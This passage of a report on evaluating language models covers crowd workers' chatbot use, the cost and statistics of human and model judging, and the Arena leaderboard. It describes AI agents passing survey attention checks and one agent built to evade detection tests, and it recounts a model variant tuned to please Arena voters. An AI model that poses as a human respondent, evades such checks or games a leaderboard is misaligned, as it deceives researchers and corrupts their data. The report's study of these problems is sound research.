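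With participants' consent, the researchers recorded how people interacted with the survey page. They flagged anyone whose copying and pasting suggested they had moved text to another program and back, and anyone who said at the end that they had used AI.

| Version of the survey | Platform | Participants | Flagged for model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes | Prolific | 50 | 4 (8%) |
| Five minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 41 (83.7%) |
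| Ten minutes | Prolific | 50 | 1 (2%) |
| Five minutes, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0 |
| Five minutes, with copying and pasting disabled | Mechanical Turk | 51 | at least 14 (27.5%), estimated by other means |

The samples are small, but the gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 3% to 19% for Prolific and 71% to 91% for Mechanical Turk.

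It is less certain that all 41 people on Mechanical Turk used a model, because the researchers could not confirm it. Self-reports could be random clicks, but they added only two people to the 39 already flagged for copying and pasting. Someone who drafts answers in another program could also look suspicious. Two researchers who read the answers independently mostly agreed on which ones looked model-written, and 80% of the participants they suspected were among those flagged. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 people flagged across the first four versions chose a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153 participants.

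There may also have been fewer than 49 separate people. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants, but none of the Prolific participants, had closely related internet addresses, which can be a sign that participants were working together.

Neither measure against model use gave a clear result. On Prolific, the number of flagged participants fell from four to none when participants were asked not to use AI, but that could easily be chance. On Mechanical Turk, disabling copying and pasting seems to have reduced model use, but 29% of the answers were now useless in another way. Participants wrote "yes" or "no" to questions that needed a sentence, or replied "traffic jam" to a question about combining people's data. Xu and Malkin recommend leaving copying and pasting enabled because disabling it made their data worse, though they think Mechanical Turk itself may have been to blame.

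The flagged participants wrote longer answers than the others (a median of 31 words against 12), and their answers were more similar to each other. Only 11% said they wanted drone operators to delete their data, compared with 30% of the others. These differences could be due to the platform rather than to using a model, since 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific.

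### Programs that take the whole survey

In the cases above, a person took the survey and used a chatbot for some of the answers, but an AI agent can complete the whole survey. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks and kept its answers consistent with an invented person's age, income and education. This shows that passing attention checks no longer proves that a participant is human, but it doesn't show how many participants are agents.

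Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others had overstated the problem and conflated different risks. One co-author of their letter works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the letter.

The best evidence on how common agents are comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person, and on several AI agents. This was a sensible precaution, because some of the tests turned out to be ones that people often fail. The researchers kept the five tests that separated people from agents best, and counted a participant as suspect if they failed any of them. Then they ran the survey on seven platforms:

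| Participants | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| People taking the survey in person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

The rate on Prolific was not significantly different from the rate in person. Mechanical Turk again had the worst result, although its 41% isn't directly comparable with Xu and Malkin's 84%. Zhang and colleagues were looking for agents, and their tests may miss people who only get help with some answers.

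More capable agents could have evaded these tests, but the researchers think this was probably rare. They had independent experts build agents to take the survey undetected. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. They never caught the one agent whose designer knew every test, but that agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about eight for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment. Agents will get cheaper, so that protection may not last. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests so that nobody can prepare for them.

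Amazon stopped accepting new customers for Mechanical Turk at the end of July 2026. Much of the older research on crowd grading used that platform, and its results may be of little use for predicting what a team would get from another platform today.

Some suspicious answers have nothing to do with AI. Litman, a researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, traced apparent bots to people in other countries who spoke little English and answered surveys for the money.

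### Ratings and clicks

Most of this evidence comes from writing tasks, but most grading of language models only requires raters to click. Chatbot use is harder to detect in these ratings because a 4 out of 5 looks the same whether a person or a chatbot chose it, whereas a pasted paragraph leaves traces in its wording and in the record of how it was entered.

Workers also have less reason to use a chatbot on tasks they answer by clicking. A chatbot can save several minutes on a 100-word summary, but a careless worker can click at random faster than they can paste in a question. Raters are probably more tempted to use one when they have to read two long answers before choosing between them.

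Xu and Malkin's survey suggests that people who use a chatbot for writing may not use it for tasks that only require clicking an answer. When the researchers tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on a multiple-choice question about a paragraph in the survey, all three answered correctly, but only 67% of the flagged participants did, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suspect that many of the flagged participants clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without paying attention. The tweet labels in Yu and colleagues' project suggest the same, since workers who had passed the tweets to a chatbot would probably have matched the models more often than chance.

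This evidence is weak, and it doesn't apply to agents, which fill in the ratings along with everything else. Researchers used to guard against automated clicking by asking people to explain their choices in writing. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that chatbots have undermined that check. Asking for a written explanation may even lead an honest but hurried rater to use a chatbot.

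Even modest chatbot use by raters could make a model judge appear to agree with people more than it does. Suppose a judge agrees with honest raters on 70% of items, but 30% of the "human" labels come from the same model as the judge and always match it. The measured agreement would be 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 100% = 79%.

### What researchers do with suspect answers

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 58 said one purpose was to evaluate model output, and 44 said they had seen answers written by a model. The survey can't show how common the problem is, since researchers who had run into it were more likely to take part, and others may have missed it. Nine of the 155 said they had used AI to fill in the survey.

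Of the 44, 41 had expected some model use, and 31 of those had taken precautions. The most common were warnings (21) and attention checks (19), followed by disabling copying and pasting (10) and CAPTCHAs (6), the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Five of the other ten said they hadn't known what to do.

To spot model-written answers, 28 of the 44 looked for a typical AI style, and the same number looked for unusually fast work. Speed may be an unreliable sign. In Xu and Malkin's survey, the flagged participants were slower, taking a median of about ten minutes compared with about six for the others, although this difference could be chance.

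Of the 44 researchers, 25 excluded answers they suspected came from a chatbot, 12 kept them with a label, and 11 analysed them separately. Six kept them and treated them like any other answer. Some researchers did more than one of these things. Seventeen rejected workers' submissions, 17 blocked workers, and seven withheld pay. Thirteen took no action against any worker.

It makes sense to be quicker to discard answers than to withhold pay, because the share of flagged participants who are honest varies by platform. If 2.4% of honest participants fail Zhang and colleagues' tests online, as they did in person, and every agent fails, then nearly two in five of the participants flagged on Prolific are honest. On Mechanical Turk, it would be about one in 28. A researcher on Prolific could discard every suspect answer and lose little good data, but refusing to pay for those answers would punish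 many honest people. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including the participants they suspected.

They recommend asking participants not to use AI and asking at the end whether they did. The request costs almost nothing and may also stop some agents. In tests in February 2026, Claude's browser agent completed 17 of 30 attempts at the ordinary survey but none of 30 when the survey asked participants not to use AI. Perplexity's agent dropped from 21 completions to 7, and Gemini's didn't complete any version of the survey.

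Researchers who need human judgement may have to supervise the work. One respondent to Velutharambath and colleagues' survey preferred a small in-house group, with regular random checks of their answers. For teams that keep using online crowds, Velutharambath and colleagues suggest analysing the data with and without the suspect answers and publishing the rules for excluding answers. Readers should know if excluding a few doubtful raters makes two chatbots swap places in a ranking.

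## What a crowd judgement costs and how many are needed

A team that discards suspect answers has to pay for new ones, so it needs to know what each judgement costs and how few it needs. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) describe in detail what they paid and what they got for it. They studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search engine finds passages about a question and a language model uses them to write an answer that cites its sources. Their dataset is called CrowdRAG-25.

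The researchers had six answers of about 250 words for each of 65 search topics, three written by freelancers and three by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Six answers make 15 pairs, or 975 across all the topics, and the researchers repeated 377 of these with the answers in the opposite order. Five crowd workers compared each of the 1,352 pairs on seven criteria, for a total of 47,320 judgements. The 420 workers came from Prolific, had English as their main language and had approval rates above 99%.

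### Where the six cents come from

Gienapp and colleagues report a price of $0.06 per judgement and $0.30 per aggregated label. They also report that workers earned about $13.20 an hour and took about 0.6 minutes per judgement, which would make each judgement cost $0.13.

The task description shows that the 0.6 minutes must be wrong. Each worker received $5.50 for a questionnaire of 15 pairs, which took 25 minutes on average. Workers rated each pair on seven criteria, making 105 judgements at 14 seconds and 5.2 cents each. The total cost, including pilot studies, platform fees and tax, was $3,672.54, or 7.8 cents per judgement and 39 cents per label. Another team should budget for these higher figures.

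The low price also depends on asking seven questions about every pair. A team that asked only one would still have to pay for the reading, so a single judgement could cost up to 37 cents, the pay for a whole pair. Workers spent 100 seconds on a pair. To read two 250-word answers in that time, they would have had to read 300 words a minute, with no time left for the questions, so many of them probably skimmed. The researchers rejected only questionnaires that took less than ten minutes, and at that limit a fast reader could read only about half of each answer.

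### What the money bought

The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for each criterion. The second column leaves out roughly the quarter of workers with the lowest reliability scores from the program MACE. The last two columns are for GPT-4o as a judge, with one prompt covering all seven criteria.

| Which answer... | All workers | Without the lowest-scoring quarter | GPT-4o and the crowd's labels | GPT-4o and itself, answers swapped |
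|---|---|---|---|---|
| better answers the query | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| is easier to follow | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| has a more consistent style | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| covers more aspects | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| gives more detail | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| is clearer about how views fit together | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.66 |
| is better overall | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

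Agreement among the workers was low. It doubled once the researchers removed the lowest-scoring workers, though such filtering always raises agreement. On about a fifth of the pairs, the five workers reached no majority on most criteria. Three of the researchers judged 30 of these pairs and hardly agreed either (average alpha of 0.03), so the answers in these pairs were probably too close to tell apart.

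GPT-4o was much more consistent than the workers but hardly agreed with their labels. Asking it about one criterion at a time made it more consistent on most criteria, but its agreement with the workers was still only between 0.00 and 0.16. Gienapp and colleagues conclude that model judges fail at this task.

That conclusion depends on the crowd being right, but in SummEval the model judge, not the crowd, agreed with the experts. Nobody collected expert labels for the ordinary pairs in CrowdRAG-25, so we can't tell whether the workers or GPT-4o did better. Unlike SummEval's crowd, these workers could at least tell the writers apart. When the researchers used the workers' votes to rank the six answers on each topic, with 6 as the top grade, GPT-4o's answers averaged 4.1 and the freelancers' 3.0. The result also covers only one model judge, which is now more than two years old.

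Two cheaper methods did worse than having workers compare pairs of answers. In the first, workers scored answers one at a time, at 12 cents per score. Scoring all 390 answers this way would have cost about $1,700, less than half the cost of the paired comparisons, but agreement between workers was low (an alpha of only 0.21), even without the lowest-scoring workers. The second method compared answers automatically with a reference answer, which cost $2.89 from a freelancer and could be reused for every new model. The researchers tested this method using the top-ranked answer on each topic as the reference. BLEU, ROUGE and a newer similarity measure ranked the other answers quite differently from the crowd, with correlations of at most 0.34.

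### How many votes it takes to tell two models apart

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a formula for the number of decisive (non-tied) votes that a pairwise comparison needs. Suppose raters prefer the better model with probability $0.5 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the preference margin. If raters had no preference, the share of $n$ votes for one model would vary around 50% with a standard error of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. The standard error is nearly the same when the margin is small.

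For a result to be significant at the 5% level, the observed share has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If the true share were exactly that far away, chance would push the observed share below the line half of the time. To get over it 90% of the time, which statisticians call 90% power, the true share has to be another 1.28 standard errors away. So

$$\delta = \frac{1.96 + 1.28}{2\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

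Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of votes needed. The last two columns of the table below give the cost at CrowdRAG-25's reported price and at the 37 cents that its workers earned for a whole pair.

| True split of votes | Decisive votes needed | At 6 cents | At 37 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% to 30% | 66 | $4 | $24 |
| 60% to 40% | 263 | $16 | $96 |
| 56% to 44% | 731 | $44 | $268 |
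| 52% to 48% | 6,575 | $395 | $2,411 |
| 51% to 49% | 26,300 | $1,578 | $9,643 |

Ties add to the bill. If 30% of votes are ties, a team needs 1,044 votes to get 731 decisive ones.

The cooking company that tested 170 prompts and got a 55% preference for its new version would have needed about 1,050 to detect a preference that small reliably. With 170 votes, it could reliably detect only a split of about 62% to 38% or wider, which is a big difference between two versions of the same product. Yet 170 is a typical sample size in published work.

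Lee applied the formula to the 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes. In six of them (18%), the margin was 0.10 or less. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which takes about 506 votes to detect, more than such pairs typically get. On other platforms, the margin was 0.10 or less in 14% of comparisons between image generators and 41% of comparisons between code-writing models.

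In the median Arena pair, one model won 82% of the decisive votes, and 26 votes would have been enough to detect that. These counts don't support Lee's description of small margins as the usual case. Lee thinks pairs with a clear winner are more likely to collect many votes. Still, a developer comparing a model with its previous version is more likely to face a close contest than someone comparing two randomly chosen models.

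When two models are close, Lee advises using a fixed, carefully chosen set of prompts. If visitors type whatever they like, one model may win on poems and the other on spreadsheets, and the wins cancel out. The margin is larger on prompts where the models consistently differ, but the result then applies to a narrower range of uses.

The argument makes sense, but the evidence for it is mixed. Among model pairs that appeared in both the Arena and MT-Bench, which uses fixed questions, the win rate varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts in the Arena as in MT-Bench. That figure probably exaggerates the gap, because hardly any Arena prompt appears twice, so the randomness of a single vote counts as a difference between prompts. Across all the pairs in each dataset, the median margin was no larger on MT-Bench (0.29) than in the Arena (0.32).

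Lee also suggests running a pilot with 30 to 100 votes and using the resulting margin in the formula. A pilot that small gives an imprecise estimate. If 56% of 50 voters prefer the new model, the true share could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. It is safer to decide in advance on the smallest margin worth detecting and budget for enough votes to detect it.

The formula assumes votes are independent, but five votes on the same pair of answers are not, because they all depend on how good those two answers happened to be. A team does better with one vote on each of 731 prompts than with five votes on each of 146, unless it wants to study how raters disagree.

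### Combining a few human labels with many model scores

A team that can't afford enough human votes can get a more precise estimate by combining the votes it has with a model judge's ratings, even if the judge is biased. Researchers call this method **prediction-powered inference**.

Suppose the cooking assistant has written 10,000 answers, and a model judge calls 80% of them good. People grade 200 answers chosen at random and call 70% of them good. The judge called 79% of the same 200 good, so it is nine percentage points too generous, and the team corrects its overall figure from 80% to 71%. In symbols, with $f$ for the judge's scores and $y$ for people's,

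$$\text{estimate} = \bar{f}_{\text{all}} + (\bar{y} - \bar{f})_{\text{labelled}}$$

The result differs by only one point from the human ratings of the 200 answers. The judge's scores show that those 200 were slightly worse than average.

That contribution is useful only if the judge's scores rise and fall with people's. Otherwise, they just add noise. The remedy is to multiply the judge's contribution by a weight $\lambda$:

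$$\text{estimate} = \bar{y}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_{\text{all}} - \bar{f}_{\text{labelled}})$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is the same as the first formula, and with $\lambda = 0$, it ignores the judge. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is right on average for any fixed weight, even if the judge is biased. The weight only affects how much the estimate varies. With $n$ human labels and a very large number of model scores, its variance is

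$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(y) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,f) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}{n}$$

This variance is smallest when $\lambda = \mathrm{Cov}(y,f)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$, where it equals $(1-\rho^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)/n$ and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. The $n$ human labels therefore give the same precision as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ human labels would without the judge.

The largest judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with those of SummEval's experts. At that correlation, 100 human labels combined with the judge's scores are equivalent to about 143 human labels alone. The judge's correlation with SummEval's crowd was roughly 0.04, at which 100 labels are still equivalent to about 100. Without the weight, a judge with that lower correlation would reduce them to the equivalent of only 52, if its scores varied as much as people's.

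In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked the same answer as the human voter in 68% of Arena comparisons. If the voters and the model each chose either side about half the time, that agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0.37. Combining 100 votes with the model's predictions would then give an estimate as precise as one from about 116 votes alone.

The method assumes the human labels are correct, so using it with labels from SummEval's crowd would only have given a more precise estimate of what that crowd thought.

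### Why the saving is rarely more than half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that any such correction can at most halve the number of human labels needed for the same precision, however many answers the judge grades. This limit holds when each answer is either right or wrong, people label a random sample, and the judge is right no more often than the model it is grading, because $\rho^2$ then can't exceed 0.5.

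For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and the judge makes ten mistakes marking the answers. At best, the judge catches all ten wrong answers but also flags ten right ones, so only half of the flagged answers are wrong. In this case $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and 100 human labels give as precise an estimate as 180 would without the judge. The judge helps less if it misses some of the wrong answers.

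A high rate of agreement with the truth doesn't solve this problem. If 90% of answers are right, a judge that calls every answer right will agree with the truth 90% of the time and still be useless. High agreement can also produce a wrong ranking. A judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time could overrate one model by 15 percentage points and underrate another by the same amount, so without a correction it can reliably rank only models that are more than 30 points apart.

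In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the gain from an automated judge's yes-or-no verdicts was often well below a factor of two. It exceeded two only when the best models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts increased the gain, but it stayed below two when the judge graded a stronger model.

The models in these experiments are old, but the proof doesn't depend on them, and a developer testing its strongest model still has no stronger judge to use. The limit can be higher for tasks that are much easier to check than to do, because a judge can then make fewer mistakes than the model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes can at most quadruple the value of the expert labels. Similarly, when crowd workers stand in for experts and their majority is right less often than the model they grade, their labels can at most double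 the value of the experts' labels.

### Choosing which answers people grade

The limit assumes that people grade a random sample, so a team might save more by choosing which items to send them. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of choosing items, using data that people had already fully labelled, so they could hide most of the labels, estimate the overall result from the rest, and see how far off the estimate was.

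The simplest way worked best overall:

1. The judge scores every answer.
2. The team sorts the answers into ten bins, from the lowest scores to the highest.
3. People grade a random sample from each bin, in proportion to its size.
4. The team averages the human grades, giving each bin its proper weight.

On three sets of human preferences, this reduced the mean squared error by 7% to 38% compared with drawing the same number of answers without the bins. The judge's scores don't enter the final average, so they can't bias it. Adding a prediction-powered correction gained little, because the bins had already used most of the information in the judge's scores. Even with the best possible weights, which Liu and colleagues could calculate only because they had all the labels, the correction reduced the error by just another 1% to 5%.

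Sending people mainly the answers that the judge is unsure about can either reduce the error or increase it. Liu and colleagues tried this on 19 systems that answer questions and cite evidence, where people had already checked whether the evidence supported each answer. It halved the error for one system, where people had given the same verdict on every answer within each of the five lowest bins, so those bins needed few labels. It raised the error by 72% for another system. The judge was almost certain that the answers in that system's top bin had support, so the bin got five labels instead of 25, but people had found support for only 77% of those answers.

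When a judge is overconfident, the people who could have caught its mistakes therefore don't see them. Lowering the judge's stated confidence reduced the error in 20 of 27 tests. Liu and colleagues recommend starting by allocating labels in proportion to bin size, and using fewer bins when labels are scarce. They also warn that scoring each system more accurately doesn't always make it easier to pick the best system.

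Leaderboards often use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next, so the usual statistical formulas don't apply. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adapts prediction-powered inference to this case.

### From $108,000 to $720

Choosing which items people judge saves far more when they are looking for something rare. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, studied programs that describe what a single neuron (one unit) in an image-recognition model responds to. To test a description such as "ground beetle", the researchers need to know which images contain one and whether the neuron responds to those and not to others.

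Workers on Mechanical Turk saw 15 images at a time and selected the ones that matched the description. They earned 5 cents per task, and Amazon charged another cent, so each image cost 0.4 cents. The researchers estimated that a task took 15 seconds, equivalent to pay of $12 an hour. Having three people label the full set of images would have cost about $600 for each of the 1,000 descriptions to be tested.

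A random sample of images would be cheaper but might contain no beetles. So the researchers used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to predict which images fitted the description. They showed workers more of the images that SigLIP matched and that strongly activated the neuron, then weighted the results to correct for the uneven selection. This gave the same accuracy with about a thirtieth of the labels.

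They saved another factor of five in how they combined the workers' answers. Workers were wrong about 13% of the time, which matters a great deal when the thing they are looking for is rare. If 1% of images contain a beetle and two workers both say they see one, the chance that it is there is only 31%:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.87^2}{0.01 \times 0.87^2 + 0.99 \times 0.13^2} \approx 0.31$$

If SigLIP's estimate were already 50%, the same two answers would raise the chance to 98%. With this extra information, two workers per image were enough. The final study used 90 images per description and cost $720. The researchers estimated that the same accuracy would have cost $108,000 without the two savings.

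The labels are no longer purely human, though, because when two workers disagree, their answers cancel out and SigLIP's prediction decides the label. This could have favoured the winning method, which used SigLIP to write its descriptions, but that method also came first when the researchers left SigLIP's predictions out of the labels.

### What a model judge costs

In 2023, *JudgeLM* described a dataset of 100,000 judgements by GPT-4 that had cost about $4,000, or 4 cents each. Gienapp and colleagues later paid $44.70 for 10,556 judgements by GPT-4o, a tenth as much per judgement.

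| One judgement | Price |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, *JudgeLM* | 4 cents |
| GPT-4o, one criterion for one pair | 0.4 cents |
| Mechanical Turk worker, one image | 0.4 cents |
| Prolific worker, one criterion for one pair, with all costs | 8 cents |
| Five Prolific workers, one aggregated label, with all costs | 39 cents |

Human judgements can cost as little as automated ones. Paying a worker to glance at an image cost the same as having GPT-4o judge two short essays, because most of the cost of human grading is paying for reading time.

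The price of automated judging hasn't simply kept falling, because the newest models can use a lot of computation before they answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) stopped using Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge because of its cost. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) compares a cheap judge, corrected for bias, with a leading model at finding the best few items in a set. The leading model found all of them for about 42 cents, while the cheap one was better value for a team that could accept missing a few. The paper warns against relying on the price ratio between the two, because it changes with prompt length, the amount of hidden reasoning and the seller's current prices.

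Chehbouni and colleagues add effects that the price leaves out, such as the energy and water that models use and the income that crowd workers lose. They point out that researchers once praised Mechanical Turk as cheap and scalable too, before the quality of its data declined and its low pay drew criticism.

The easiest cost to overlook is that of checking the automated judge against people. To measure how often the two agree to within five percentage points, when the true figure is around 80%, a team needs about 246 human labels. At 39 cents each, these cost $96, more than twice the $42 that 10,000 GPT-4o judgements would cost. Expert labels would cost far more. Each new model also needs its own human labels, because a judge can overrate one model and underrate another. If the team chooses the answers for these checks at random, it can use the same labels in prediction-powered inference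 at no extra cost.

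## The Arena leaderboard and its volunteer voters

Arena ranks language models using votes from unpaid volunteers. Anyone can type a question on its website, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site as Chatbot Arena in April 2023. It later became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had ranked 427 text models using 9,241,799 votes. At the 37 cents per pair that the CrowdRAG-25 workers earned, those votes would have cost about $3.4 million.

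Developers and the press follow the ranking closely, so companies have a strong reason to do well on it by any means the rules allow.

### From a prompt to a vote

The site reveals the two models' names as soon as the visitor votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking. After each vote, the site picks a new pair of models, even if the visitor continues the same chat. Visitors can also choose two models by name to compare, or chat with just one, but neither affects the ranking directly.

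Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into anonymous battles, and these votes have counted toward the leaderboard since May. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these battles tend to involve longer and harder prompts. The votes also showed two new biases, toward the answer on the left and toward models from the same company as the one the voter had just been talking to. Arena estimates both effects and removes them from the scores.

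Arena filters votes after they are cast because it doesn't screen voters in advance. It discards votes from conversations where someone tried to find out which model was answering, for example by asking "What is your name?", which removes less than 4% of votes. It also limits the number of votes it keeps on the most common prompts, which removes about another 10%. Since September 2025, it has also dropped voters whose choices look statistically abnormal. None of these filters can show whether a voter read both answers in full or checked a fact, and Arena doesn't select voters to match any wider population.

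### From votes to scores

The share of battles a model wins is a poor measure of its quality, because a mediocre model can win most of its battles if it meets weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a score $R$ and predicts the result of a battle from the difference between two scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Two models with the same score each have a 50% chance of winning a vote between them. A lead of 100 points gives the stronger model a 64% chance, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%, or odds of ten to one. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 1,000 points to every score would not change these chances.

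A program looks for the scores that make the actual votes most probable. Suppose model A beats B in 75 of 100 battles, which is odds of 3 to 1. The formula puts A about 191 points ahead. If B beats C in 60 of 100, or 1.5 to 1, B is about 70 points ahead of C. A and C have never met, but these scores put A about 261 points ahead of C, which implies odds of 4.5 to 1 and a win rate of 82%. If A and C then meet and A wins only 70%, no set of scores can match all three results exactly, so the program uses the scores that fit them best overall.

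Such compromises are common, because which model wins often depends on the kind of prompt.

Arena originally used Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Elo usually adjusts both players' scores after every game, so the result depends on the order of the games. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) explain that scores updated this way never settle on fixed values, which is useful if the players are changing. Fitting all the votes at once gives stable scores, which suits models that stay the same.

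In early September 2026, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese summary of the rankings, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points and the company's Claude Opus 4.6 was second with 1505. Putting these scores into the formula gives

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-2/400}} \approx 0.503$$

So the leader should win about 50.3% of the battles between the two models. Confirming such a small lead would take about 317,000 decisive votes between them, according to the sample-size formula for pairwise comparisons. The two models had a combined 99,288 votes against all opponents.

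The Bradley–Terry model also uses battles against other opponents, but the order of the top two models was still uncertain. Their 95% confidence intervals overlapped, at 1502 to 1512 for the leader and 1501 to 1509 for the runner-up.

By 22 November, five newer models had overtaken both. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 1527 points and its Gemini 4 Argon had 1520. That seven-point lead gives Carbon an expected win rate of 51.0%, and confirming it would take about 26,000 decisive head-to-head votes. On software prompts, the top two models that day were one point apart, at 1549 and 1548 (Arena, 2026). Confirming that lead would take nearly 1.3 million head-to-head votes, while the whole category had 3.1 million votes across all 427 models.

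To show this uncertainty, Arena publishes a "rank spread" next to each rank, though headlines usually give only the rank. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models whose whole confidence interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank also counts every model whose interval overlaps with its own. By this rule, Claude Fable 5 could have been anywhere from first to sixth or lower in early September. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, listed eighth with a score of 1494 ±9, could have been first.

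The scores also depend on how often each model is compared with others. Researchers at the University of Michigan compared several ranking methods and found that Bradley–Terry scores were accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons (Michigan Engineering, 2025). Otherwise, a new model could look stronger than it was. Glicko, a method from e-sports, worked best when the number of comparisons was uneven.

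Arena introduced an improved weighting scheme the same month, which gives each battle less weight the more often its matchup appears. This stops frequent matchups from dominating the scores, but new models still lack votes. The weighting also widened the confidence intervals, which now reflect the uncertainty in the scores more accurately.

### Style control

In 2024, some small models ranked surprisingly high. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users thought was much better. LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena at the time, suspected that voters were rewarding long answers with a lot of formatting. To test this, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added terms for style to the Bradley–Terry model:

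$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z$$

Here $P$ is the chance that A wins, and $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the two models' scores, in units of about 174 Arena points. The new term is $\gamma z$, where $z$ measures how much longer A's answer is than B's and $\gamma$ measures how much that difference affects votes. The program estimates $\gamma$ and the scores together from the votes. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, $\gamma$ will be large, and models will get less credit for wins that answer length can explain.

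The researchers divided the length difference by the combined length of the two answers, so 20 extra words matter a lot if the other answer has 20 words and hardly at all if it has 500. They then normalised the result so they could compare it with the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit of $z$ is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer longer by that much would win 56% of the time against an equally good model. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 43 points, more than the 34 that separated first place from fifteenth in November 2026.

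| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus seems to have lost votes mainly because it wrote plain text. On the harder prompts, the full adjustment moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second place to a tie for first and GPT-4o mini from fourth to eleventh.

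The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the right one. Longer answers are often better, as when a model works through a maths problem step by step, and the adjustment can't separate voters' liking for length from their liking for the reasoning. LMSYS acknowledged this and said it wanted to run randomised experiments. Style also affects votes differently on different tasks. Arena noticed this with search answers and turned off the adjustment for its search ranking in August 2025. Voters may also respond to unmeasured aspects of style, such as warmth, jokes or emojis.

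### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 and announced that one of them, Maverick, had an Arena score of 1417, which put it second overall, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Meta said in the announcement that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", and added in a note under a chart that this version was optimised for conversation. It was a different model from the Maverick that people could download.

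Within days, users noticed that the version on Arena wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis, while the public version didn't. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles so that people could see what voters had preferred. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please voters, and Arena changed its own rules. Meta replied that it tries out many custom variants, and denied training the models on test questions.

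Arena then tested the public version, which entered the ranking in 32nd place. In November 2026, it was 260th of 427. Gemini 2.0 Flash and all three listed versions of GPT-4o ranked above it.

The votes for the experimental version were probably genuine, and a developer who wanted a chatty model could have learned something useful from them. But the score gave developers little information about the version they could use, which Meta had evidently preferred to release.

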